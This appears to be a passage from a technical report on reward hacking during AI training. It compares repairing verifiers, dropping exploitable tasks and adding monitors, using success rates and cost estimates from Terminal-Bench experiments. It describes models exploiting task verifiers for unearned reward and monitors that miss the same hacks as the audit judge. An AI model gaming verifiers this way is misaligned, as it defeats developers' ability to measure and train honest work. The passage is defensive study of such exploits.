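When an audit finds an exploit, the developer can repair the verifier, drop the task or train on it with monitoring. The cost-based rule treats a repair as a fixed cost, but a repair can also make the verifier reject honest work. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Zhong and colleagues, repairs made when the attacker had access to the verifier lowered a stronger model's attack success rate to 12.9%, compared with 17.1% without access. But the repaired verifiers accepted only 64.3% of honest attempts, compared with 78.4%.

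If the policy tried to cheat in 10% of episodes and succeeded at these rates, hacks would account for about 2.2% of the rewards with the stricter repairs and 2.4% with the others. That is a small improvement for losing nearly a fifth of the honest rewards. The stricter repairs might still be worthwhile against known exploits, which succeeded less often after them.

Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the verifier. Zhong and colleagues describe one in which doing the work properly and taking a shortcut produce the same observable result. For such tasks, the developer must redesign the environment or drop the task.

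Dropping tasks is simple, and the developer may lose little by it if they have thousands of similar ones. Without hints, Opus 5 successfully attacked 18 of the 102 tasks that Zeng and colleagues hardened. Dropping those 18 would have removed every hack seen in that test, but a new test would probably find some on the other 84. The developer should therefore measure the hack rate on the remaining tasks with new attempts.

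Monitoring can reduce the cost of exploits that the audit misses. In the example with 30 exploits, suppose a monitor detects hacks early enough to lower the extra cost of a late exploit from $5,000 to $500. The best audit then takes 55 hours instead of 170. The combined cost of the search and the expected losses falls from about $22,000 to $10,500, so the monitor is worth using if it costs less than about $11,500.

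This saving depends on the monitor detecting exploits that the auditors missed. If it uses the same model and instructions as the audit's judge, it may miss the same exploits, and their cost will stay at $5,000. The developer can check for this before shortening the audit by testing the monitor on hacks that the judge wrongly classified as honest work.
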